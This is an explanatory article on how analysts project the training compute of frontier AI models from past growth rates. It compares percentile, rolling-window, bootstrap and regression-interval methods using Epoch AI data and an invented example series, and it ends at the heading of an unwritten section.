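# Scenario bands for AI training compute built from past growth rates

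## What scenario bands are and why people make them for AI compute

A scenario band is the range between a low and a high projected path for a quantity, usually with a central path between them. In work on AI, that quantity is often training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train one model. The training compute of the largest models has grown severalfold every year for more than a decade. When growth is this fast, small differences in the assumed growth rate soon lead to large differences in projected compute, and a band shows that range on one chart.

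### Counting compute

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP measures the amount of computation, while FLOP/s (FLOP per second) measures how fast a chip does it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models, estimates that OpenAI used 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train GPT-3, the language model it released in 2020. The largest known training run in Epoch AI's mid-2026 list of findings is for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is about 1,700 times as much as GPT-3, or a little over three orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

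Nearly all such figures are estimates. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) describes two ways to make them. An analyst who knows the model's design and the length of its training can count the operations directly. Otherwise, the analyst multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and the training time. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, peaks at roughly 990 trillion operations a second in a 16-bit number format, so 100,000 of them running for 100 days at 40% of peak would perform about 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Developers seldom publish the share of peak speed they achieve. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) assumes anything from 20% to 60%, which would put the total in this example between 1.7 × 10^26 and 5.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The starting point of a projection can therefore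 be uncertain by a factor of three.

Both methods cover the final training run only. Developers rarely disclose how much computing they spent on the experiments that came before it.

### Growth factors and logarithms

A growth factor is the number a quantity is multiplied by each year. Training compute that grows 4x a year doubles every six months, because 4x is two doublings. For any growth factor g, the doubling time in months is 12 × log 2 / log g.

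If growth holds steady, compute after t years is

C(t) = C(0) × g^t

and on an ordinary chart this is a curve that hugs the floor and then shoots up. At 4x a year, the final year alone takes up three quarters of the vertical axis. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log C(t) = log C(0) + t × log g

which is a straight line whose slope is the logarithm of the growth factor. With logarithms to base ten, 4x a year is a slope of 0.6, so compute gains an order of magnitude about every 20 months. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated the falling costs of 53 technologies in the same way, because a cost that changes by a constant percentage also becomes a straight line.

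There is also a statistical reason to use logarithms. Forecasts of a series that grows steadily and cannot fall below zero tend to be wrong by a factor, such as two, rather than by a fixed number of operations. On the original scale, such errors have a long upward tail. *Prediction Intervals* (Chatfield, 1998) explains that logarithms usually make them more symmetric, and that limits calculated in logarithms keep their stated probability when converted back. If the errors are symmetric in logarithms, the converted central forecast is a median, and the average of the possible outcomes lies above it. The middle of a band also depends on the scale, so halfway between 10^26 and 10^28 FLOP is 10^27 in logarithms but about 5 × 10^27 in plain numbers.

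### What people want the bands for

Lawmakers have written compute thresholds into statute. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission must amend that figure when it no longer reflects the state of the art (European Commission, *Article 51*). California's SB 53 sets its threshold for a "frontier model" at 10^26 operations, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). More models pass a fixed threshold every year, and a projection helps regulators estimate how many more. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the EU threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update.

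Planners of electricity supply need to know how much power a single training run may draw. Epoch AI and EPRI, the Electric Power Research Institute in the United States, started from compute growth of 4x to 5x a year, divided out the effects of more energy-efficient chips and longer training runs, and estimated that the largest runs in 2030 would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. People who forecast AI capabilities also use compute as an input. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists "compute-centric models" among the main ways of estimating when AI will match people at most economically valuable work. Investors can use a compute path to estimate costs. On Epoch AI's figures, growth of 4.6x a year up to 2030 implies a single training cluster that costs about $200 billion.

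### The recipe

The usual way of building a band from past growth is common practice more than anyone's named method. It has four steps.

1. Choose a record of past models. It might hold every notable model, or only frontier models, the largest by training compute when released. Epoch AI's rule for a frontier model in its 2024 study of compute growth was a place among the ten largest to date.
2. Extract growth rates from the record, either by fitting a line through the logarithms or by working out a separate growth factor for each year or other period.
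3. Pick a low, a central and a high rate. Often these are percentiles, a percentile being the value below which a stated share of the observations falls. With the 10th percentile as the low rate, a tenth of past rates were lower still.
4. Compound each rate forward from a starting level.

If training compute starts at 10^26 FLOP and grows 3x, 4x or 5x a year, after two years it reaches 9 × 10^26 FLOP on the low path, 1.6 × 10^27 on the central path and 2.5 × 10^27 on the high path.

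Epoch AI ran a version of this in 2024 with two growth rates instead of three. Its analysts started from GPT-3 and compounded at 4x and 5x a year up to the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. The two paths reached 1 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, 2 × 10^25, falls between them. For Google's Gemini Ultra, nine months later, the paths reached 4 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25, against an estimate of 5 × 10^25. The fit is good, but the analysts had taken their rates from data through May 2024, which included both models. The exercise therefore supports the view that growth had been steady, but it is weak evidence that someone in 2020 would have chosen those rates.

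Making scenario bands requires judgement at every step, most visibly in the choice of growth rates. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), which projects how many models will pass the legal thresholds, combines a historical growth rate of 6.3x a year with a forecast rate of 3.4x and gives the forecast three times as much weight. The paper calls that weighting "a subjective choice" and shows results for other weightings in an appendix.

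### Four things that look like the same band

On a chart, the recipe produces a shaded region that widens to the right. At least four kinds of statement can be drawn this way, and they commit the forecaster to very different things.

A forecaster who publishes a set of "what if" scenarios claims only that a quantity will reach about a certain level if certain things happen. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) projects that data centres will consume 9% to 17% of US electricity by 2030. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) lists the conditions behind these figures, but the conditions don't show how likely they are to be met. The low scenario, 9%, assumes that most of the projects now under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning are running by 2030. The medium scenario, 13%, assumes that all the projects under construction, three quarters of those in advanced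 planning and a tenth of those in early planning are running by then.

A confidence interval for the growth rate is a range for the average past rate. Epoch AI's fit for frontier models gave growth of 5.3x a year between 2010 and May 2024, with a 90% confidence interval of 4.9x to 5.7x. The interval is narrow because the slope is estimated from many models over many years. It doesn't measure how far a single year or model strays from the trend line. A band made by compounding 4.9x and 5.7x forward therefore shows only the uncertainty about where the trend line runs, assuming the trend continues. The next record-breaking model can land well outside that band even if the interval is correct.

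Chatfield defined a prediction interval as an upper and a lower limit between which a future value should lie with a prescribed probability. He kept the term "confidence interval" for quantities that are fixed but unknown, such as an average. The shaded region in Epoch AI's power forecast with EPRI runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so the forecasters put an 80% chance on the power draw of the largest training run falling inside it. This is a much stronger claim than a confidence interval for the trend, because it has to allow for scatter around the trend as well as doubt about the trend itself. Even so, the stated probability usually applies to each date separately, not to the whole path. Chatfield pointed out that if a forecaster issues a 95% interval for every month of a year, the chance that at least one month falls outside is much greater than 5%.

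A judgemental range records what people believe. In March 2025 Epoch AI asked 13 of its staff to estimate the median and the 10th and 90th percentiles of investment in the largest training run of 2028. Such a range can reflect information that is missing from past data, such as a construction plan announced the week before. Farmer and Lafond accepted that expert opinion is valuable but noted that experts share the same information, follow one another and sometimes have a stake in the answer. For several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. Chatfield, summarising the evidence, wrote that judgemental intervals are generally too narrow.

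These kinds can be combined, and the same Epoch AI study of compute thresholds contains three of them. Its "conservative", "median" and "aggressive" scenarios lead to 61, 235 and 528 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030. The study describes the outer two as "plausible extremes" and gives them no probability. The shading around each scenario is an 80% interval that reflects uncertainty about the price-performance of chips, the length of training runs and the way compute is spread across models. It leaves out uncertainty about investment, because each scenario follows its own investment path, ending in 2030 at $30 billion, $200 billion or $1 trillion for the largest cluster. Reading the shading around the median scenario as an 80% forecast of the number of models would therefore miss the largest disagreement in the study, which is between the investment paths. The team used the staff percentiles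 to check the paths it had chosen.

The low and high paths in the percentile recipe may be labeled "10th" and "90th percentile". These are percentiles of past growth rates, and they don't establish that 80% of future outcomes will fall between the two paths. Readers can make a similar mistake here by treating the band as a prediction interval.

Intervals can be scored when they have a stated probability. One counts the share of outcomes that fell inside them, known as coverage, and compares it with that probability. Intervals issued at 80% should contain about eight outcomes in ten. If they contain five, the forecaster was overconfident; if they contain all ten, the intervals were probably wider than necessary. A band of "plausible extremes" has no stated probability to compare with coverage. An outcome inside it is weak evidence of skill, since a wide enough band would contain anything,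 and when an outcome falls outside, the forecaster can reply that the extremes were never meant as limits. The band's conditional claims can still be checked. If investment did level off at $30 billion, one could see whether about 61 models had passed the line. Even with a stated probability, a single miss shows little, because 80% intervals should miss about one outcome in five. It takes many resolved forecasts to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one, and Sarma and colleagues found that forecasters of advanced AI do not yet have them.

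Researchers disagree about whether planners need the probability at all. Farmer and Lafond argued that good plans require the probabilities of the possible outcomes, and that a single-number forecast can be dangerous if people take it too seriously. Sarma and colleagues advise decision-makers to use forecasts to structure scenarios, as defence planners do when they prepare for a contingency without first agreeing on its odds. The need for odds depends largely on the decision. A legislator deciding whether a threshold needs a procedure for updating it can do without them, since even Epoch AI's conservative scenario puts dozens of models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030. But a utility choosing between building for 4 gigawatts and building for 16 needs the odds, because both are plausible and a mistake in either direction would be expensive.

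## Which record of past growth to use

The choice of which past models to include can shift a scenario band more than the statistical error in any one growth rate. Epoch AI's database holds more than 3,500 models. An analyst can use all the notable ones (those that pass Epoch AI's test of importance), only frontier models, or only models in a single field such as language. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI fitted a growth rate to each of these records, using models released up to May of that year. The last column below shows each rate compounded over five years, with the results for the two ends of its interval in brackets.

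| Record | Period | Growth per year (90% interval) | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x (3.7x to 4.6x) | 1,200-fold (690 to 2,100) |
| Frontier models (running top ten) | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x (4.9x to 5.7x) | 4,200-fold (2,800 to 6,000) |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5x (7.4x to 12.2x) | 77,000-fold (22,000 to 270,000) |

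After five years, projections from the central growth rates for notable models and notable language models differ by a factor of 67. Projections from the two ends of a single interval differ by much less, about threefold for notable models, twofold for the top ten and twelvefold for language models. Even switching from notable models to the top ten changes the five-year result by a factor of 3.6, which is more than the spread within either of their intervals.

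Epoch AI calculated the intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the models in a record, refitting the line to each sample and measuring how much the slope varies. This shows how much the rate depends on which models happened to be in the record, but not whether the analyst should have used a different record.

The growth rate at the frontier depends on how the frontier is defined. Epoch AI's earlier rule counted a model as large-scale if the logarithm of its compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for a two-year window. On the 2024 data, that rule gives growth of 3.7x a year (3.4x to 4.0x), against 5.3x for the running top ten. The intervals don't overlap, and after five years of growth at these rates, projected compute differs by a factor of six. The size of the top group has little effect on the rate, which stays between 5.15x and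 5.44x for any group from the top five to the top twenty.

The 9.5x rate is high because language models were catching up with the largest systems in other fields. They were small by comparison in 2017, and by about 2020 they had become the largest systems themselves. From then until May 2024, the top ten language models grew about 5x a year. Someone who compounds 9.5x forward from today's frontier is assuming a second catch-up, even though there are no larger systems left to catch up with.

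A record can also be too small to use. Training compute for OpenAI's flagship GPT models grew by an estimated 10.9x a year, but there were only five of them, and the 90% interval runs from 4.0x to 62.6x. Over five years, that range compounds to between a thousandfold and almost a billionfold increase. Short periods can also produce wide intervals. For notable models released between February 2022 and May 2024, the interval was 1.5x to 11.8x a year.

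Newer data give rates close to those for the 2024 frontier. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated on 5 November 2026, puts growth since 2020 at 5x a year for frontier language models, defined as the five largest at any time. Epoch AI's mid-2026 list of findings gives a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. For notable models of all kinds, Epoch AI gives 4.4x a year in the headline of its chart and 4.7x (4.3x to 5.2x) in the table of results. Over five years, that small difference compounds to a factor of 1.4.

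### Why training runs have outgrown the hardware

Records of hardware show slower growth. Analysts often measure chip capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the installed capacity of AI chips from all the major designers has grown about 3.3x a year since 2022. *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026), a short summary of the estimate, gives a 90% interval of 2.7x to 4.1x. Epoch AI's longer record, which covers only Nvidia chips, shows growth of 2.3x a year since 2019.

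Sales of new chips give a more current picture. Epoch AI found that the combined computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. Installed capacity is roughly the sum of past sales, so if sales keep growing at that rate, installed capacity will soon grow about as fast, as older chips become a smaller part of the total. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a November 2026 finding that compute capacity grew 2.6x in a year, which fits this pattern.

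The machines that developers train on have shown similar growth. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected data on 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025 and fitted a trend to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they began operating. Peak speed grew 2.5x a year (2.4x to 2.7x). Counting only company-owned systems raises the rate to 2.7x, and also taking each chip's speed in the fastest number format it supports raises it to 3.0x. The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so the narrow interval understates the uncertainty about the whole.

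At 5x a year, training compute grows about 3,100-fold in five years, and at 2.5x a year, hardware grows about 98-fold. Training compute could grow faster than hardware because developers increased both the computing speed and the length of their runs. The ten largest runs became 1.4x longer each year between 2019 and 2025. Pilz and colleagues estimated that the speed needed for the largest runs grew 3.4x a year over the same period. Multiplying the two gives growth of about 4.8x a year, close to the rate for frontier language models.

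Developers could also devote a larger share of their chips to one run. Throughout the period, the largest company systems were about ten times as fast as the largest runs required. The speed required grew slightly faster than the speed of the systems, 3.4x a year against 3.0x, although the difference could be chance. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* gives a lower figure for growth in the speed used in frontier runs, 2.4x a year, barely above the 2.3x for Nvidia's installed chips. If that is right, longer runs explain even more of the gap.

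Neither kind of extra growth can last. If runs kept getting 1.4x longer each year, a 100-day run would become a 540-day run in five years. A share of the world's chips can't exceed 100%, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) calculates how soon that limit could matter. OpenAI's computing power grew about 4x a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. Suppose two leading developers together hold 20% of the world's AI compute, and theirs keeps quadrupling each year while the total triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, their compute could grow little faster than the total.

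The limit comes sooner for a single run because a developer also needs chips to serve customers and run experiments. Epoch AI's Josh You estimated in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 chips. OpenAI had around 500,000 in total at the time.

The best record therefore depends on how far ahead the band reaches. For the next year or two, the frontier record is the better guide to the largest runs, since developers still have some room to make runs longer and use more chips. For five years or more, at least the low path should use a hardware rate. Forecasting how many models will cross a legal threshold also requires the record of notable models, because most models that cross it will not be the largest yet trained.

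### Errors in the compute estimates

All the training rates above rest on estimates for individual models. When a developer publishes enough detail, Epoch AI prefers counting the operations to working from chips and training time. For a typical language model the formula is

training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

where the parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and the tokens are the pieces of text it trains on, counted again each time it goes through them. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much again, which makes six operations. A model with 100 billion parameters that goes through 2 trillion tokens once needs about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

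For some closed models neither method is possible, so the analysts estimate compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, they fit a curve relating compute to score, using models whose compute they know, and read off the compute that matches the closed model's score. This overestimates compute when a developer has found a way to get better scores from the same amount. Epoch AI tries to limit this error by comparing models of similar efficiency.

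According to *Estimation*, part of Epoch AI's documentation for the database, the true value should lie within a factor of 3 of a "confident" estimate, 10 of a "likely" one and 31 of a "speculative" one, each with 90% probability. The GPT-4 estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP is speculative because Epoch AI had to rely on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time. Its 90% range therefore runs from 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The top of that range exceeds the central estimate for every later model on Epoch AI's list of notable models.

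Large errors in individual estimates don't necessarily distort a growth rate fitted to hundreds of models, because the errors mostly cancel if some estimates are too high and others too low. Errors that drift over time are a bigger problem. If the estimates were accurate in 2020 but three times too high by 2025, true growth of 4x a year would look like 5x. Epoch AI states that its fit assumes unbiased estimates, and its confidence interval doesn't account for the possibility that they are biased. The risk of drift has probably grown, since estimates for recent closed models depend most on test scores and second-hand reports.

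### Which models enter the record, and when

In the 2024 study, a model counted as notable if it had more than 1,000 citations, set a new best result on a recognised benchmark, was historically important or had many users. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* now sets the citation threshold at 5,000, and staff can add models they judge equally important. It also includes any model whose training cost exceeds $1 million in 2023 dollars or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is higher.

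The cost rule selects models partly by their training compute, the quantity the analyst wants to measure. Expensive models are included automatically, while cheap ones must qualify through use, results or reputation. The threshold for automatic inclusion also rises with the cost of the most expensive model. Both effects tend to raise the average compute of recent entries, and so the fitted growth rate. The citation criterion tends to do the same, because recent papers have had little time to collect 5,000 citations. Rates fitted before and after the change in the rule are not strictly comparable.

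Late additions further distort the data for recent years. Epoch AI tries to add the most prominent releases within days, but less prominent models can take months. The data for a recent year therefore cover mainly famous models at first, most of them large, and include more of the smaller ones later. This can make the trend through all notable models look steeper at first than it does a year later.

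A record of only the largest models suffers less from this, but it depends heavily on a few estimates. In *Frontier training compute*, Poleg charts the highest estimate to date in Epoch AI's file, with data to August 2026, and warns that figures for recent months may change. Older entries also change. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system that the 2024 study set aside as an outlier because of its size, is now listed at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, below several earlier models.

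Growth fits leave out models without a compute estimate. Epoch AI's latest published fit for notable models uses the 428 that have both a release date and a compute figure. To find undisclosed models above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI searched benchmark results for models that scored as well as those known to be that large, and then estimated their compute. This search will miss large models that their developers found disappointing or never released.

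### The largest known run

Grok 4, released in July 2025, is still the largest run on Epoch AI's list, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The next largest are Grok 3, at 3.5 × 10^26, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, at 2.1 × 10^26, both from February 2025.

The figure for Grok 4 is partly inferred. Epoch AI estimated that training took 246 million H100-hours, based on known details of Grok 3 and assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up from it. Palazzolo reported in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI said it had used ten times as much compute for Grok 4 as for Grok 3 on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. That ratio is one clue to the total, but it doesn't determine it because it covers only one stage of training.

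By late 2026 this record was well over a year old, and it is hard to tell whether anyone has broken it. Epoch AI acknowledged in May 2026 that it had limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025. The 5x growth rate therefore describes 2020 to early 2025 much better than it describes the period since. People on internet forums have guessed that some models released in 2026 used more than 10^27 FLOP, usually based on how many chips a developer is thought to have. These guesses may be right, but they don't belong in a record of past growth alongside estimates with a documented method.

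The hardware for a much larger run exists. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has a capacity of about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. Training one model on all of it for 100 days at 40% of peak speed would take about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, ten times the estimate for Grok 4. This capacity is not evidence that a developer has done such a run. A developer can also choose a smaller final run. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, while probably spending more on development overall, including experiments.

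This uncertainty affects a band's starting level as well as its growth rate. An analyst who starts from 5 × 10^26 FLOP in December 2026 is treating a figure from July 2025 as current. If the frontier had kept growing 5x a year, it would have reached about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026, and every path in the band would start about ten times too low. It is safer to start the paths in July 2025, the date of the last firm estimate, and let the band widen from there.

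## Turning past growth into a low, a central and a high rate

An analyst can derive low, central and high growth rates from the same record in at least four ways: percentiles of yearly growth, percentiles of growth over longer windows, percentiles of a trend refitted to resampled data, and a regression prediction interval. The resulting bands can differ widely because some methods measure how much growth varies from year to year, and others measure how precisely the data determine the average growth rate.

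An invented series shows the differences. Suppose the largest training run grew by these factors over ten years, in this order:

4, 8, 2.5, 5, 12, 3, 1.5, 6, 4, 2

Sorted, the factors are 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 12. Together they multiply compute by about 1.04 million. The low and high rates below are the 10th and 90th percentiles, except in the last row, where they are the limits of an 80% interval.

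| Method | Low | Central | High | What the range describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentiles of yearly growth, R's default rule | 1.9x | 4.0x | 8.3x | Growth in a single year |
| Percentiles of yearly growth, (n + 1) rule | 1.5x | 4.0x | 11.5x | Growth in a single year |
| Percentiles of three-year windows, R's default rule | 3.2x | 4.0x | 5.4x | Average growth over three years |
| Bootstrap of average growth | 3.1x | 4.0x | 5.1x | The long-run average |
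| Prediction interval for yearly growth | 1.6x | 4.0x | 10.1x | Growth in the next year |

### Percentiles of yearly growth

This method uses the compute of the largest model to date at the end of each year. The analyst divides each year's figure by the previous year's, takes the logarithms of these ratios, sorts them, reads off the percentiles and converts those back into growth factors. A year without a new record counts as 1x. Grok 4 is the largest documented run so far, so 2026 will count as 1x unless someone documents a larger one by the end of the year.

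The median of the ten values is 4x, since the fifth and sixth are both 4x. Averaging the logarithms and converting back also gives 4.0x. The ordinary average of the factors, 4.8x, is a poor central rate because compounding it over ten years gives a 6.5-million-fold increase, about six times what the series reached.

The 10th and 90th percentiles usually fall between two observations, so the analyst needs a rule for interpolating. R Documentation's *Sample Quantiles*, part of the manual for the statistical language R, lists nine. R's default puts the percentile p (written as a fraction) at position 1 + (n − 1)p in the sorted list of n values. For the 10th percentile of ten values, that is position 1.9, nine tenths of the way from the lowest value to the second lowest. The logarithms to base ten of 1.5 and 2 are 0.176 and 0.301, so the calculation is

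0.176 + 0.9 × (0.301 − 0.176) = 0.289, or 1.9x

The 90th percentile is at position 9.1, a tenth of the way from 8x to 12x:

0.903 + 0.1 × (1.079 − 0.903) = 0.921, or 8.3x

Another standard rule, which the statistics packages Minitab and SPSS use, puts the percentile at position (n + 1)p. The two positions are then 1.1 and 9.9, much closer to the extremes:

0.176 + 0.1 × (0.301 − 0.176) = 0.189, or 1.5x

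0.903 + 0.9 × (1.079 − 0.903) = 1.061, or 11.5x

From the same data, the high rate is 4.3 times the low one with R's default and 7.5 times with the (n + 1) rule. The statisticians Rob Hyndman and Yanan Fan, who catalogued the nine rules in 1996, recommended a third rule, which gives a low rate of 1.7x and a high rate of 10.3x. Excel has separate percentile functions for R's default and the (n + 1) rule, so its users also have to choose.

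*Sample quantiles* (2017), a blog post from the statistical software company SAS, compares all nine rules for calculating quantiles. The rules differ most in small samples with wide gaps between neighbouring values, and hardly at all with 100 or more observations. A yearly record of AI compute has at most a couple of dozen values, with the widest gaps usually at the ends, so anyone who publishes a band based on these quantiles should name the rule used.

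### What ten years of data can support

The (n + 1) rule has an advantage for forecasting that follows from an argument about ranks, which assumes only that the years are exchangeable. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines a sequence as exchangeable if every ordering of it is equally likely. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable, but a series in which growth is gradually slowing is not, because its high values tend to come first.

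Now add next year's growth factor to the n past ones. If all n + 1 are exchangeable, next year's is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to n + 1, as *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) explains. It is the lowest of them all with probability 1/(n + 1) and the highest with the same probability. It therefore falls between the lowest and highest past values with probability

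1 − 2/(n + 1) = (n − 1)/(n + 1)

For ten years this is 9/11, or 82%, so the full range of the invented series, 1.5x to 12x, gives only slightly more than 80% coverage. A 90% range needs 19 years (18/20), and a 95% range needs 39. With fewer years, an analyst can reach those levels only by making a further assumption, such as a shape for the distribution.

With ten years of data, R's default rule puts the 10th percentile between the lowest and second-lowest values, and the 90th between the second-highest and highest. By the same reasoning, the range from second-lowest to second-highest has a 7/11, or 64%, probability of containing the next year's value, so a band from R's default has a probability between 64% and 82% of containing it. If log growth were equally likely to take any value between two fixed limits, that probability would be 65% for R's default and 80% for the (n + 1) rule. Other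 distributions give somewhat different results. Wang and Girolimetto (2026) caution in *conformalForecast*, a paper on forecasting software, that interpolated percentiles do not automatically have the exact guarantee.

The 82% is also an average over all the ten-year records that could have occurred. The range from lowest to highest is wide in records that happen to include an unusually slow year and an unusually fast one, and narrower in records that include neither. If the years are independent, about one record in ten produces a range with less than a two-thirds chance of containing the next year. The analyst can't tell from the record alone whether it is one of these. The 82% doesn't limit how far outside the range the next year might fall.

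Epoch AI's frontier record starts in 2010. Yearly figures from 2010 to 2025 give 15 growth factors, and even their full range would have only an 87.5% probability of containing the next year's factor. That probability assumes that all 15 factors are exchangeable, but Epoch AI found that frontier growth slowed around 2018. Using only the seven growth factors after 2018 would lower the probability to 75%.

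### Rolling multi-year windows

A planner often cares more about growth over several years than in any single one. To measure it, the analyst takes every run of, say, three consecutive years, multiplies the three growth factors and takes the cube root. The first window in the invented series gives 4 × 8 × 2.5 = 80, or 4.3x a year. The eight windows together give

4.3x, 4.6x, 5.3x, 5.6x, 3.8x, 3.0x, 3.3x, 3.6x

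The three-year averages have a median of 4.0x, and R's default quantile rule gives 10th and 90th percentiles of 3.2x and 5.4x. This range is much narrower than the one for single years because fast years offset slow ones within a window. Since it describes three-year averages, it suits a projection of about three years better than a forecast for next year.

Eight windows contain much less information than eight independent observations because neighbouring windows share two of their three years. If the years are independent, the averages for neighbouring windows have a correlation of 2/3, and those for windows two steps apart have a correlation of 1/3. Individual years also count unequally, since the 12x year is in three of the eight windows and the first and last years are in one each. Forecast errors overlap in the same way. Wang and Girolimetto note that the errors of good forecasts h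 steps ahead behave approximately like a moving average of order h − 1, so each error is correlated with the h − 1 errors before it.

Ten years of data contain only three non-overlapping windows of three years each. If the first window starts in year one, the growth rates are 4.3x, 5.6x and 3.3x. If it starts in year two, they are 4.6x, 3.8x and 3.6x, so shifting the start by a year narrows the range from 3.3x–5.6x to 3.6x–4.6x. By the rank argument, the range of three exchangeable windows contains the next one with probability 2/4. An 80% range would need nine separate windows, or 27 years of data. Overlapping windows use the data more fully, but counting each as an independent observation overstates the evidence.

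### Bootstrapping the trend

The low and high rates can also come from bootstrapping, which Epoch AI used for its growth intervals. The analyst draws models from the original record with replacement to make resamples of the same size, so some models appear more than once in a resample and others not at all. The analyst then refits the growth trend to each resample and takes the low and high rates from percentiles of the resulting slopes. Epoch AI used 1,000 resamples in its 2024 study.

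The simplest version for the invented series draws ten growth factors at random from the ten, with replacement, and takes their geometric mean. Over many repetitions, the 10th and 90th percentiles of these means are about 3.1x and 5.1x. Yet growth was below 3.1x in four of the ten years and above 5.1x in three.

The bootstrap range is narrow because it describes the average. *Uncertainty Quantification*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, explains that statisticians originally defined the bootstrap as a way to simulate the sampling distribution of an estimate, or how much the estimate would vary if the data were collected again. More data make an average more precise but don't make individual years less variable. If the record covered 40 years and each of the ten growth factors had occurred four times, R's default percentiles for a single year would still be 1.9x and 8.3x, but the bootstrap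 range would shrink to about 3.5x to 4.5x. With enough data it would shrink almost to a point, even though next year's growth could still be 1.5x or 12x.

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of OpenAI's top models grew 5.3x a year, the same rate as for the running top ten. The 90% interval for OpenAI is much wider, at 2.5x to 10.2x, because the estimate uses far fewer models over a shorter period. This is not evidence that OpenAI's growth varied more from year to year.

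The range also depends on what is resampled. Fitting a trend line to the eleven yearly levels of the invented series, including the starting one, and resampling those levels instead of the growth factors gives a slope of 4.1x and a bootstrap range of only about 3.9x to 4.4x. This range is too narrow because the method treats each level's distance from the line as independent, but in a series built by compounding, a 12x year raises every later level. In records of real models, the distances are partly related, because each model is a separate project but a chip shortage can hold many of them below the line at once.

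Low and high rates taken from a bootstrap interval also depend on its percentiles, which are worth checking. Epoch AI's study gives a range of 3.1x to 7.3x for top language models after mid-2020, but it is labelled a 90% interval in the text and an 80% interval in the summary table. If 80% is correct and the bootstrapped growth rates are roughly lognormal, the 90% interval would be about 2.7x to 8.2x.

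### A regression prediction interval

A regression can also produce a range for a new observation. The analyst fits a line to the logarithms of past compute and calculates

ŷ ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

Here ŷ is the line's value at the future date x, s is the typical distance of past points from the line, n is the number of points and x̄ is their average date. The multiplier t sets the interval's probability. For an 80% interval, *Forecasting with regression* gives a multiplier of 1.28, which is close to t when there are many points, but t is larger when there are few.

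Each term under the square root represents one source of error. The 1 represents the scatter of the new point, 1/n represents uncertainty about the height of the line, and the last term represents uncertainty about its slope, which matters more the further x is from the middle of the data. Without the 1, the formula gives a confidence interval for the line. With a long record, the other two terms become negligible, and the scatter is the entire source of uncertainty, according to course notes from the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

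In the invented series, the line has a slope of 4.1x a year and s is 0.23, measured in logarithms. For the year after the record ends, the square root is 1.19 and t is 1.38, so the interval extends 0.38, or a factor of 2.4, to either side of the line. Dividing the interval's lower end, the line and the interval's upper end by the latest level gives low, central and high growth of 3.5x, 8.3x and 20x for the coming year.

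Those rates look odd because the series ended at half the trend line's value. The central forecast multiplies a normal year's growth of 4.1x by two to return compute to the line. This catch-up is plausible if the last model was small for reasons unlikely to recur, but there is no reason to expect it if a year of low growth leaves a lasting gap.

The alternative is to put the interval on yearly growth, which makes no assumption about a return to trend. The ten logarithms have an average of 0.602 and a standard deviation of 0.276, so the interval is

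0.602 ± 1.38 × 0.276 × √(1 + 1/10)

or 0.20 to 1.00, which converts to 1.6x and 10.1x. This is close to the result of the (n + 1) rule, but it comes from all ten values instead of the two at each end.

Both versions assume that the errors follow a normal distribution. According to Penn State's lesson on simple linear regression, *SLR Estimation & Prediction*, a prediction interval depends strongly on this assumption, whereas a confidence interval for the line depends on it much less in large samples. Fitting the line averages over many observations, which reduces the effect of non-normal errors, but a single new observation carries its full error. The low and high rates come from the tails of the distribution of log growth, and ten years of data are too few to check whether those tails are normal.

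### Intervals from past forecast errors

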